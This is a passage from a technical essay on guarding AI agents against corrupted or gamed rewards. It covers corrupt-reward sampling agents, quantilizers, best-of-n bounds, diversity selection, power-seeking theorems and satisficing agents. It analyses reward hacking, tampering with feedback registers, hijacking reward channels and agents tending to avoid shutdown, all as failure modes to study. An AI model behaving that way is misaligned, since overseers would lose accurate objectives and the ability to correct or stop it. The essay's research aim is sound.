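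The repair is to compare policies by where their reward comes from. Over a long run, a policy spends a fixed share of its time in each state (the theory assumes that this share does not depend on where the agent starts). A state's contribution to the policy is that share multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of *n* states "supports" a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/*n*, and so at least δ in total. For example, a policy that loops through four states spends a quarter of its time in each. If two of the states have a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0, the first two contribute ¼ each and together support the policy at level ½.

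The general agent then works as follows:

1. Estimate the long-run value of every policy, and which states that value comes from.
2. Choose a collection of supporting sets, each with its own policy, such that no state belongs to two sets. If several collections are possible, take one that covers the most states. If there are none, report that δ is too high.
3. Pick one state at random from all the states covered.
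4. Follow the policy whose set contains that state.

Only one set can now contain the shower, so the agent can include at most one of the twenty shower policies. The robot can still end up in the shower, but only with the probability assigned to that set.

### Why larger sets get better odds

Picking a state first and then its policy means that a policy's chance is proportional to the size of its set. This matters for the guarantee. Let *M* be the number of states covered by all the sets together. A policy whose set has *n* states, *c* of them corrupt, earns a true reward of at least δ(1 − *c*/*n*), and the agent follows it with probability *n*/*M*. Multiplying the two gives δ(*n* − *c*)/*M*. Adding this up over all the sets gives a total of at least δ(1 − *m*/*M*), and therefore

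regret ≤ 1 − δ × (1 − *m*/*M*).

The result does not depend on the size of each set, so it makes no difference where the corrupt states lie. This would not hold if the agent chose every policy with equal probability. Suppose three policies have supporting sets of 1, 4 and 15 states, and one of these 20 states is corrupt. The table gives the share of the guaranteed reward δ that the agent loses.

| Set containing the corrupt state | Loss when odds follow set size | Loss with equal odds |
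|---|---|---|
| The set of 1 | 1/20 | 1/3 |
| The set of 4 | 1/20 | 1/12 |
| The set of 15 | 1/20 | 1/45 |

With δ = 0.6, the agent is sure of an average true reward of 0.57 in the first case and only 0.40 in the second. A policy that gets all its reward from one state depends entirely on that state's reward being true, whereas if a policy draws on fifteen states, their rewards are very unlikely to all be false. The four-step proposal, which picks one of *k* dissimilar plans with equal probability, does not account for this difference.

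The requirement applies only to the states that support a policy's value. Two policies may still pass through the same rooms on the way to those states and do the same damage there. The model can't represent this damage because it has no negative rewards.

### Obstacles to using the general agent

Everitt and colleagues offered the general agent only as theory because steps 1 and 2 require an enormous amount of computation, even on a small board. A board with 25 squares and five possible actions on each has 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that assign one fixed action to every square. The agent would have to evaluate them all, then search through combinations of their supporting sets for a collection of sets that do not overlap.

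The guarantee may also be weak when the agent has to travel between rewards. An agent that spends 90% of its time on unrewarded travel collects at most 0.1 per step on average. No set can then support a policy at a level above 0.1, so the bound on regret is at least 0.9. This is still better than the near-total regret a maximizer can suffer, but it is of little use to a designer.

The paper speculates about how such an agent would fare in two familiar cases. In the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent could give up about a fifth of its observed reward and choose from a large range of winning policies. An agent that hijacks its reward channel might gain far more than 20%, so the threshold would have to be much lower to include policies that don't hijack it. But hijacking may take a long and deliberate sequence of actions, which would make such policies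 rare among those that meet the threshold.

### The gridworld experiment

The experiments test the simple agent, which picks a state and stays there. The environment is a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have a reward of 0.1. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. Everitt and colleagues compared this agent at three thresholds with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state. One version was epsilon-greedy, with 10% random actions, and the other used softmax. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

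The table shows the average true reward. The last row is a calculation rather than a result from the paper. It shows what an agent would earn by picking among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Sampling agent, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
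| Sampling agent, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Sampling agent, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Equal chances (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the sampling agent did far better than both kinds of Q-learning while giving up almost no observed reward. With four, its average observed reward was between 0.915 and 0.926, compared with 0.924 for epsilon-greedy Q-learning, which spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile.

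Results varied widely between runs. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.39, about what one would expect if roughly four runs in five earned close to 0.9 and the rest earned almost nothing. An average of 0.738 therefore describes an agent that usually does well but sometimes fails completely, rather than one that does moderately well each time. This is a great improvement on Q-learning where a single failure is tolerable, but where it isn't, a 20% chance of failure is very high.

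The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so the threshold should make no difference and the average should be near 0.45. The average was 0.378 at the lowest threshold and only 0.049 at the highest, where the proof implies at least 0.8 × ½ = 0.40. The program must have departed from the definition, perhaps by settling on a tile before it had found the goal, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy. The results for two and four goal tiles are better evidence because they match the theory well.

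The experiment does not test the diversity requirement, because when an agent can stay in any state it likes, each state can be its own supporting set, and requiring the sets to be separate has no effect. It is evidence only for choosing at random, in a case where most of the options were good. In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that the loss may be much larger when there are many corrupt states or few high-reward states.

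### What later work took up

No published algorithm seems to implement the general agent. Later research has instead developed other ways to deal with false rewards, some of which also depend on the states a policy reaches.

The original paper's preferred remedy, where possible, was to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2*m* states, a majority vote always gives the right answer, and the agent doesn't need to choose at random. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applied the idea to neural network agents in a game where they gather apples but can also tamper with the registers that hold their feedback. An agent trained on ordinary approval mostly gathered apples but tampered when it passed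 close to a register. The agent with decoupled feedback ignored the registers.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, by Vanessa Kosoy, shows how to compute a related kind of sampling agent, a quantilizer that faces unknown penalties on states. The resulting policy can choose actions based on the current state alone. Because the penalties belong to states and not to policies, twenty routes to the shower would share one allowance. However, the method gets this protection from a trusted reference distribution and does not require separate sources of reward.

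The nearest practical relative is a method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, which penalizes a policy for visiting states that a trusted base policy seldom visits. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of *r* over the states and actions that the base policy encounters. If Δ*S* and Δ*V* are the new policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations, then

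Δ*V* ≥ (1/*r*) × (Δ*S* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Here χ² is the density ratio averaged over the states and actions that the new policy encounters, minus 1. With *r* = 0.6 and a proxy gain of 2, the true reward is certain to improve if χ² is 4, but not if it is 9. A quantilizer caps the density ratio, whereas this method penalizes the average ratio. A second neural network estimates the ratio by learning to distinguish the states that the new policy visits from those that the base policy visits.

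The experiments support the idea that closeness in actions can be misleading. In a diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stayed close to it in actions, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far out of the healthy range. The table compares χ² penalties on actions with χ² penalties on the states and actions a policy encounters. It shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

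| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In these results, each penalty was set to the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer normally could not measure. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

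The penalty may have no strength that works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for one in four gridworlds, using ten training runs in each. The penalty had to be weak enough for a policy trained on the true reward to outrank the safe starting policy, and strong enough for that same policy to outrank one that hacked the reward. In many cases no strength met both conditions. If a real improvement takes the agent as far from its usual states as the hack does, and the hack has the higher score, the hack ranks first under every penalty of this kind.

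## A worked example: one plan picked at random from five dissimilar ones

The agent that samples among policies with separate sources of reward needs far too much computation to build, but a cruder version would be easy to run. A program draws 100 plans from a base distribution, keeps five that differ from one another, and executes one of the five at random. We can use elementary probability to work out what the random choice and the diversity requirement each contribute.

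### The cap on a plan drawn from a sample

Suppose the program draws *N* plans independently from the base distribution *D*, keeps *k* of them, and executes one of the *k*, each with probability 1/*k*. It may use any rule to decide which plans to keep, such as the highest scores or the greatest distances. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that it executes plan *a*. Then for every plan,

*P*(*a*) ≤ (*N*/*k*) × *D*(*a*).

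To prove this, let *C* be the number of times *a* turns up among the *N* draws. The program can keep at most *C* copies of *a*, so for any list of draws it executes *a* with probability at most *C*/*k*. Each draw is *a* with probability *D*(*a*), so the average of *C* over all possible lists is *N* × *D*(*a*). The overall probability of executing *a* is therefore at most *N* × *D*(*a*)/*k*.

The same argument works for a group of plans, such as all those that involve breaking the law. The density ratio never exceeds *N*/*k*, which is the cap of a quantilizer with *q* = *k*/*N*. For *N* = 100 and *k* = 5, *q* is 0.05 and the cap is 20.

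The proof doesn't depend on how the program picks the *k* plans, so the diversity requirement doesn't change the cap. But *k* has to be the number of plans the program actually keeps. If only two of the 100 are good enough to keep, the cap is 50.

Best-of-n is the case *k* = 1, with a cap of *n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities for this case. If no two plans have the same score, best-of-n returns plan *a* with probability

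*F*(*a*)ⁿ − *F*⁻(*a*)ⁿ,

where *F*(*a*) is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than *a*, and *F*⁻(*a*) is the share that scores lower. For the top-scoring plan, *F* is 1 and *F*⁻ is 1 − *D*(*a*). If that plan has a base probability of 0.0001, best-of-100 returns it with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00995, which is 99.5 times its base probability. So a rare plan at the very top comes close to the cap. A common plan can't, because a plan that already makes up half of the base distribution can at most double its probability.

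Many designs first discard candidates that are not good enough. Suppose a share *s* of the base distribution passes this filter and the program draws until *N* plans pass. Each of these is plan *a* with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*s*, so the cap becomes *N*/(*ks*). If one plan in ten passes, the cap rises from 20 to 200. Collecting *N* passing plans takes *N*/*s* draws on average, so the cap is still the average number of draws, including discarded ones, divided by *k*.

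A prompt can also act as a filter. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers asking a language model that imitates people to write as an extremely capable person. This improves the model's answers but also makes bad outcomes more likely. For instance, the model may write as a biologist whose invention raises the risk of engineered pandemics. If such a prompt in effect restricts the model to one writer in a thousand, *s* is 0.001 and the cap on a lottery among five of 100 answers is 20,000.

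### What the cap implies for errors in either direction

If the hidden costs of plans are never negative, the cap limits the expected hidden cost to *N*/*k* times that of the base distribution, just as it does for a quantilizer. Real scores err in both directions, and there the guarantee needs a different assumption. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the quality of a score by its mean squared error over the base distribution. Let ε be the square root of that error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average gap between the score and the true value of the executed plan to

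√(*N*/*k*) × ε.

With 100 draws, this is 10ε for best-of-n and about 4.5ε for a random pick from five. It applies whether plans hide losses or benefits. Carey found that only imitation is safe when hidden value has no limit on either side. The two results are consistent, because Carey's adversary relies on enormous errors that a known mean squared error rules out.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that any method of selecting from the samples will, in some cases, fall short of a better policy by at least ¼ × √*C* × ε, where *C* is the better policy's average density ratio and is at least 16. A designer who wants results far better than the base distribution usually gives must therefore either risk a large error or improve the score.

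### Three kinds of harmful plan

The cap only says how bad things can get. How often the program really executes a harmful plan depends on how the harmful plans score and how much they resemble other plans. Consider again the program that has to cut an office building's electricity bill, now with a larger variety of plans and new invented numbers. Three kinds of harmful plan are possible:

- **Copies of one exploit.** Plans that tamper with the meter make up 2% of the base distribution. They are nearly identical, and they outscore everything else.
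- **Odd plans.** Another 1% of plans score about as well as honest ones but are unlike any other plan, including one another. One runs the computers off a petrol generator in the basement. Another runs a cable from the building next door.
- **A shared step.** Of the plans that are good enough, 90% turn off the basement fans at night, which slowly lets damp into the walls.

The table treats each kind separately and shows the chance that the program executes a plan of that kind.

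| How the program chooses | Copies of one exploit | Odd plans | Shared step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 2% | 1% | 90% |
| Highest score of 100 | 87% | 1% | 90% |
| Random pick from the top five of 100 | 40% | 1% | 90% |
| Random pick from five dissimilar plans of 100 | 17% | 20% | 90% |

### Copies of one exploit

The program that picks the highest-scoring plan tampers with the meter whenever at least one of its 100 draws is a tampering plan. The chance that it draws no tampering plans is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.133, so it tampers about 87% of the time.

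Let *X* be the number of tampering plans among the 100 draws. These plans rank highest, so the top five include min(*X*, 5) of them, and the chance that a random pick from the top five executes one is the average of min(*X*, 5) divided by 5. The average of *X* is 2, and *X* exceeds 5 only about 1.5% of the time, so the average of min(*X*, 5) is 1.98 and the chance is 39.6%. An exact quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 would give 0.02/0.05 = 40%.

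If the tampering plans score as near-copies on the diversity metric, the program keeps at most one. If it always keeps one when it has drawn any, it tampers with probability 0.867/5, or about 17%. That is less than half the figure for the top five, but almost nine times the figure for imitation. Over ten separate tasks, the program would have an 85% probability of tampering at least once, compared with 18% for a program that executed a single random draw each time.

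The two safeguards matter at different sample sizes, as the table shows for the same 2% of tampering plans.

| Plans drawn | Highest score | Random pick from the top five | Random pick from five dissimilar plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 40% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

With 20 draws, the random choice provides nearly all the protection, because tampering plans seldom come up more than once and there are few copies to remove. With 1,000 draws, about 20 are tampering plans. Without the diversity requirement, they fill all five top places, and choosing at random among the five makes no difference. All the protection then comes from the requirement, which limits the copies to one place in five however many the program draws. Designers who want to use large samples therefore have a good reason to add it, provided that the harmful plans resemble one another.

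This protection depends on the metric. Suppose the same 2% is split equally among five methods of tampering, and the metric treats them as five different plans. Each method has a probability of 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 0.33, of appearing among 100 draws, so the sample contains 1.65 of the methods on average. If the program keeps all of them, it tampers 33% of the time, and the diversity requirement loses most of its effect.

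### Plans unlike everything else

The odd plans score no better or worse than honest ones, so ranking by score doesn't favor them. Each of the top five plans, including the first, has a 1% chance of being odd.

A program that keeps the five most dissimilar plans will instead choose the odd ones first. It draws one odd plan on average, and it can keep all the odd plans it draws unless there are more than five, which happens about one time in 2,000. The chance of executing an odd plan is therefore almost exactly 1/5, which is 20 times the base probability and the most the cap allows.

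How strongly a program favors odd plans depends on its selection rule. A common aim is to make the smallest distance between any two members of the set as large as possible, which researchers call max-min diversification. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) describes a simple method that starts from some item and repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything already in the set. Finding the best possible set is computationally hard, but this method always achieves at least half the best possible smallest distance. It also picks odd plans early. If one plan is farther from all the others than any of them are from each other, the method always chooses it first or second.

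*Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026) notes that the max-min aim is particularly vulnerable to noisy data points. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) examines when a selection rule must include an outlier, defined as an option farther from every other option than any two of the others are from each other. A rule that minimizes the largest distance between any option and its nearest chosen neighbor must always include the outlier, but the max-min rule need not. In the paper's counterexample, three options lie at equal distances from one another and a fourth lies far away. Any three of the four include two of the ordinary options, which are as close together as any pair in the set, so leaving the outlier out does not reduce the smallest distance between chosen options.

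This is not much comfort, because replacing any member of a set with an outlier never makes the set worse under the max-min rule. The replacement leaves the distances between the other members unchanged and adds only larger ones, so the smallest distance stays the same or increases.

Odd plans are often harmless, but the 20% figure assumes that every odd plan in the pool is harmful. Suppose instead that 10% of plans are odd and one in ten of these is harmful. The sample then contains about ten odd plans, which usually take all five places, so the program executes a harmful plan about 10% of the time. That is still ten times the rate for a program that imitates, and the program now almost never executes an ordinary plan.

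One remedy is to discard the few strangest candidates before looking for variety. Discarding the five strangest of 100 would nearly always remove the harmful odd plans in the original example. But it would also remove unusual good ideas, and it wouldn't prevent meter tampering if the copies of that plan are similar to one another.

A pool may contain both kinds of harmful plan. If 2% of plans tamper with the meter and a further share *p* are odd and harmful, picking from the top five leads to harm about 40% of the time, and picking from five dissimilar plans does so about 17% + 20*p* of the time. In this example, the two rates are equal when *p* is a little over 1%, and removing the copies then has no net benefit. A designer would need to know how common each kind is to tell whether the diversity requirement helps.

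### A step that most plans share

If 90% of acceptable plans turn off the basement fans, and neither the score nor the metric takes the fans into account, each plan on the list has a 90% chance of turning them off, so all five plans in the lottery probably do the same damage. Increasing *k* doesn't change that 90% chance, nor does picking the plans that differ most in other ways.

The cap gives no protection here because 20 times 90% is more than 100%. The base distribution may also be much safer than the pool of acceptable plans. Suppose only 1% of what building managers do would save enough electricity to pass the threshold, and 90% of that 1% involves turning off the fans. Then about one plan in a hundred in the base distribution both passes and turns off the fans. Applying the threshold raises that share to 90% before the program chooses a plan.

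A metric that compares what happens to the fans can reduce the harm. If it compares nothing else and the program maximizes the total distance between pairs, the program will keep two plans that turn the fans off and three that don't, or the reverse. That lowers the chance of damage from 90% to 40% or 60%. But designers who know enough to include the fans in the metric could reject every plan that turns them off, which would lower the chance to zero. A diversity requirement is more useful when designers know which features might matter but not which values of those features are harmful.

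### Retargetable decision rules

Acceptable plans may often share a dangerous step, because many goals are easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and has plenty of resources. Turner and Tadepalli's results on this tendency are about rearrangements of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome the agent can bring about.

Let *A* be a set of outcomes that don't require the agent to stay on, and *B* a larger set of outcomes that do. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives a variant of the original function, and repeated swaps give all its variants. A rule is retargetable from *A* to *B* if, whenever it favors *A*, rearranging the utilities makes it favor *B*. Suppose there are *n* such rearrangements, and different starting variants never lead to the same result. Each variant that favors *A* then has *n* variants of its own that favor *B*, so at least *n* times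 as many variants favor *B* as favor *A*. Turner and Tadepalli also show that *B* is at least as likely as *A* under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of all variants.

Their Pac-Man example has one ending in which he dies and two in which he survives, so *n* is 2. Consider a satisficer that picks at random among all endings with a utility of at least 3, and give the three endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order. Death gets the 0 in two of the six orders, and the satisficer then always survives. In the other four, death and one of the surviving endings both pass the threshold, and it picks each half the time. Averaged over the six orders, Pac-Man survives with probability

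(2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6 = ⅔.

He also survives in two thirds of the orders with a maximizer, or with an agent that picks an ending at random without looking at the utilities. Making the agent less ambitious doesn't change this average. If nine outcomes out of ten required the agent to stay on, the average would be 90% for all three agents, as with the basement fans.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for agents that draw *k* outcomes uniformly at random and take the best, and for quantilizers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. They also prove a more general theorem that covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. A rule that also requires dissimilar options isn't covered, because it uses the distances between options too, but it may show an even stronger tendency. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game they analyze,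 a player who leaves the first room can reach many more distinct screens than one who stays, with other rooms, items and scores. Of five very dissimilar final screens, almost all would probably require leaving the room.

The argument is about choosing among outcomes rather than single actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that presses random buttons in a game soon loses, while an agent that picks a random ending and can reach it has to survive first. Planners that choose among complete plans are more like the second agent. The argument also depends on what the agent is able to do. DQN, an early method that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to its rewards could make it leave.

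The assumption of a uniform base distribution is crucial. Suppose a base distribution gives death in Pac-Man a probability of 98% and each of the other two endings 1%. Whatever the utility function, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 can at most double the probability of survival, to 4%. Swapping the utilities does not swap the base probabilities, so the quantilizer can't be retargeted. If people usually let themselves be interrupted and seldom collect resources they don't need, a quantilizer that imitates them has the same kind of protection, although a high threshold or a small *q* can weaken it.

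"Most variants" also means most rearrangements of the utilities, which may be a poor guide to the goals designers would give an agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to the earlier theorem about optimal agents that Turner and Tadepalli built on, and expects many of the same criticisms to apply to its extensions. An agent acts on the values it has, so the behavior of agents with rearranged values is not direct evidence of how it will behave. An agent can also prefer to keep its options open without seeking enough power to disempower humanity.

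One of Thorstad's counterexamples concerns how to count outcomes. In the theorem, an agent tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of connected states in which the agent can only count sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most utility functions favor going there. If that prediction is right, the designers can easily remove the danger. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict behavior in the first place.

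This objection seems right about predictions that rest on counting alone. They depend on how finely someone divides up the world, as did the number of corrupt states in the household robot's shower. But the objection has less force against a lottery over plans, whose risk depends on the share of acceptable plans that contain the dangerous step. The theorem gives designers a reason to estimate that share, and if they can recognize the step, they can do so by drawing a few hundred acceptable plans and checking them.

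### Sampling candidates and searching for them

The cap of *N*/*k* holds only if every candidate is drawn from the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the corresponding point about best-of-n, which can return only what the underlying model produces. Its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces that exploit and on the number of draws. A program that must return five dissimilar plans may have to search outside the base distribution, because a sample of ordinary plans may not contain five that differ enough.

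The simplest way to go further is to keep drawing until the program has five dissimilar plans, discarding any that are too similar to those it has kept. Suppose 99.9% of the base distribution consists of variations on four common plans, and the other 0.1% consists of strange ones. The program soon finds the four common plans, but the fifth has to be a strange one and takes about 1,000 draws. The program then executes a strange plan one time in five, which is 200 times the base rate. The cap still holds if *N* is the average number of draws, since 1,000/5 = 200, but *N* now depends on how rare the fifth plan is rather than on the designers' choice.

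If the strange plans have a combined base probability of one in a billion, the program needs about a billion draws to find one, and the cap is 200 million. Few programs would draw that often, but a search algorithm can reach the same result much faster. It might build a plan step by step to be as far as possible from the plans it already has, without taking into account how likely a person would be to do the same. The cap no longer applies because there are no draws to count. A plan that people would carry out once in a billion tries can be one of the five, and the program then has a one in five chance of executing it. With 100 ordinary draws, the chance would have been at most 20 in a billion, or one in 50 million.

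A common check would not reveal the change. Researchers often measure how far a system has moved from its base distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the plans the system executes. Beirami and colleagues showed that for best-of-n it is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. For 100 draws, this limit is about 3.6 using natural logarithms.

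Now take a program that follows the base distribution 80% of the time and executes the one-in-a-billion plan the other 20%. Its divergence is

0.2 × log(0.2/10⁻⁹) + 0.8 × log 0.8 ≈ 3.6.

By this measure the two programs are about equally close to the base distribution, although the highest density ratio is 100 for one and 200 million for the other. The logarithm makes an enormous increase in the probability of a single rare plan look small. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that put increasing weight on the largest ratios. The most extreme of these is the logarithm of the highest density ratio itself, so it would clearly distinguish the two programs. Its bound for best-of-n is log *n*, which agrees with the cap for *k* = 1.

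Designers who want both variety and the cap can fix the number of draws in advance and have the program search only that sample for dissimilar plans. If the 100 draws contain only three plans that differ enough, the program can fill the other two places with plans picked at random from the same sample. It still keeps five plans, so the cap stays at 20, but some of them may be much alike.

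## Quantilizers trained on human play in three control tasks

The calculations so far assume that a program can draw plans from the base distribution itself, but in practice it often has to draw them from a neural network trained to imitate people. In 2019, Carey, who also proved the theorems on hidden value, tested how well quantilizers work with such a network. The experiments had no diversity requirement, so they tested only selection from the best fraction of human behavior.

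### Three tasks with a flawed score

Carey took three environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, and changed the reward the agent receives.

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and must reach a finish line on the right hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. The true reward is −1 per time step, so finishing faster is better. The proxy reward is the car's position at each time step, which runs from about −0.5 at the start to 0.5 at the finish. Crossing the line ends the episode, so the car stops collecting proxy reward. An extra 100 steps at an average position of 0.2 would add 20 points to the proxy score and subtract 100 from the true score. The maximizer stayed on the right hill without finishing.

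Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Its true reward is one point per time step plus the distance it moves forward. The proxy is the average forward lean of the ankle over the episode. Forward lean is a sensible proxy because designers of simulated walkers have used it to encourage a good gait, and it correlated with true reward when people controlled the robot. But the average ignores how long the episode lasts, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell over.

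In the Atari game Video Pinball, the proxy is the on-screen score. A player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and keep it bouncing there indefinitely by nudging the table. Carey supposed that the designers dislike this trick and defined the true reward as the score minus λ times the share of time the ball spends between those bumpers. The maximizer used the trick, and how badly it did depends partly on the designers' choice of λ.

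| Task | Human attempts | Players | Maximizing algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | The experimenter | SARSA |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Carey and a student volunteer | PPO |
| Video Pinball | 380 | People recorded for the Atari Grand Challenge, a public dataset | Rainbow |

All three algorithms are standard reinforcement learning methods. Carey chose SARSA for Mountain Car because it does well there when trained on the true reward, whereas a deep Q-learning agent got stuck even with that reward. The maximizer's failure in that task is therefore due to the proxy, not a weak learner.

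### How the quantilizers learned

To train a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human attempts by proxy score, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a network to predict what the player did in each situation, a method called behavioral cloning. The second baseline was the plain imitator, trained on all the attempts (*q* = 1).

The paper is inconsistent about *q*. The method description gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results caption lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs, and the main finding concerns 0.01. This section uses the caption's values, which leave the network with roughly the following numbers of attempts to learn from.

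| Task | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 450 | 225 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper | 1,918 | 959 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 190 | 95 | 38 | 4 |

In Hopper, the trained agent applied the average push to each joint instead of drawing a push at random. The players had used six keys to push each of three joints one way, the other way or not at all, and the networks learned how likely each push was. If half the players push a joint forward and half push it back, the average is no push, which none of them chose. The average can also be a force, such as 0.3, that no player could apply.

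This matters because the cap on harm depends on drawing plans from what people did. Carey also proved that a strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to a plan that never occurs in the demonstrations. The Hopper result therefore supports copying the best attempts but provides little evidence for choosing at random.

### Results against both baselines

In all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high proxy score but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward. Outperforming the maximizer was fairly easy, and easier than outperforming imitation, because each task contained an exploit that the maximizer found.

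| Task | True reward against the maximizer | True reward against imitation | Proxy score as *q* falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Higher | Somewhat lower | Rises |
| Hopper | Higher | Much higher at *q* = 0.01, little different at larger *q* | Rises |
| Video Pinball | Higher | Somewhat lower | No clear trend |

Plain imitation was the best of the three methods in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Copying people provided the protection, and using the proxy score to choose which people to copy made the results slightly worse.

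### Why the method did best without a guarantee

Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for a quantilizer's guarantee, because its penalty can only lower the true reward below the score. The guarantee limits how much a quantilizer can lose through hidden costs, but a quantilizer may still fail to beat imitation.

It also applies only to an exact quantilizer. Carey names two sources of error that can break it. The agent has only a sample of human attempts, not the distribution behind them, and the network only approximates the distribution it should draw from. Both errors were probably worst in Video Pinball, which had the fewest recordings and required the network to learn from images of the screen. An exact quantilizer's average proxy score can never fall as *q* shrinks, and it rises whenever the remaining attempts score better than the ones dropped. The trained agents'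 average proxy scores showed no such trend, so the agents can't have been close to exact quantilizers.

Conditions in Hopper were much more favorable. The players made their 3,835 attempts in about four hours, or less than four seconds per attempt, so most attempts presumably ended almost at once in a fall. The average attempt therefore left much room for improvement. Even the top 1% contained 38 attempts. Carey expected the gain because the attempts with the most forward lean also had higher true reward.

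The score therefore tracked the true reward well among human attempts but very badly for the maximizer, which could lean in ways that no person had tried. *Embedded Agency* calls this failure extremal Goodhart and lists it among those that tend to appear only at higher levels of optimization. In Mountain Car, the score was less accurate even among human attempts, because ranking them by position favors time spent on the right-hand slope, whereas the true reward depends only on how soon the car finishes.

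### Agents that aim for a target

The SatisfIA project restrains its agents without human recordings by having them look for a policy whose expected return equals a target, such as 20 apples.

In 2023, researchers tried to build such agents from Q-learning. The simplest version had a setting λ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent aimed for a value a fraction λ of the way from the lowest to the highest value among its actions. If no single action had that value, it made a weighted random choice between two actions. In bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks among options with random payoffs, the return rose in proportion to λ, as the theory predicts.

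Return is no longer linear in λ when actions affect what comes later. In one simple two-step problem, the agent takes the better first action with probability λ and then earns 20λ, for an average of 20λ². Setting λ to 0.5 therefore yields 5, rather than the 10 a linear relation would give. A boat-racing game showed a similar curve. As a result, a designer can't choose a return by setting λ, or tell from λ how close the agent is to maximizing.

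A second version kept track of the target itself. Rescaling the target at each step to fit between the lowest and highest returns still possible provably achieves the original target on average, if the values are correct. Subtracting each reward from the target can miss it on average, because luck can put the remainder out of reach. Suppose the target is 10. Half the time the first step gives a reward of 15 and the episode ends, and half the time it gives a reward of 1 and the agent goes on to collect the other 9. The average return is then 12.5.

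The rescaling rule worked less well than plain subtraction when the values were learned, because it needs accurate estimates. Ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the best action first, so an agent whose estimates are all half the true values still acts correctly. Under the rescaling rule, an agent with a target of 10 that believes the maximum is 10 when it is really 20 will maximize and get 20. Something like this happened in the experiments early in training, when the networks underestimated returns and the agents chose maximizing actions. A variant that learned the upper and lower limits separately still had this problem after 100,000 steps, when its policies had settled. The methods showed promise in bandits but fell short in more complex environments.

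*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several targets at once and uses planning instead of reinforcement learning. The algorithm calculates its policy from an explicit model of the environment, which avoids the trouble with learned values if a good model is available.

### What a small training error does to the cap

Training a network to approximate a quantilizer raises a similar difficulty. Let *t* be the total variation distance between the network's distribution and the exact quantilizer's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of plans. The cap on plan *a* then becomes

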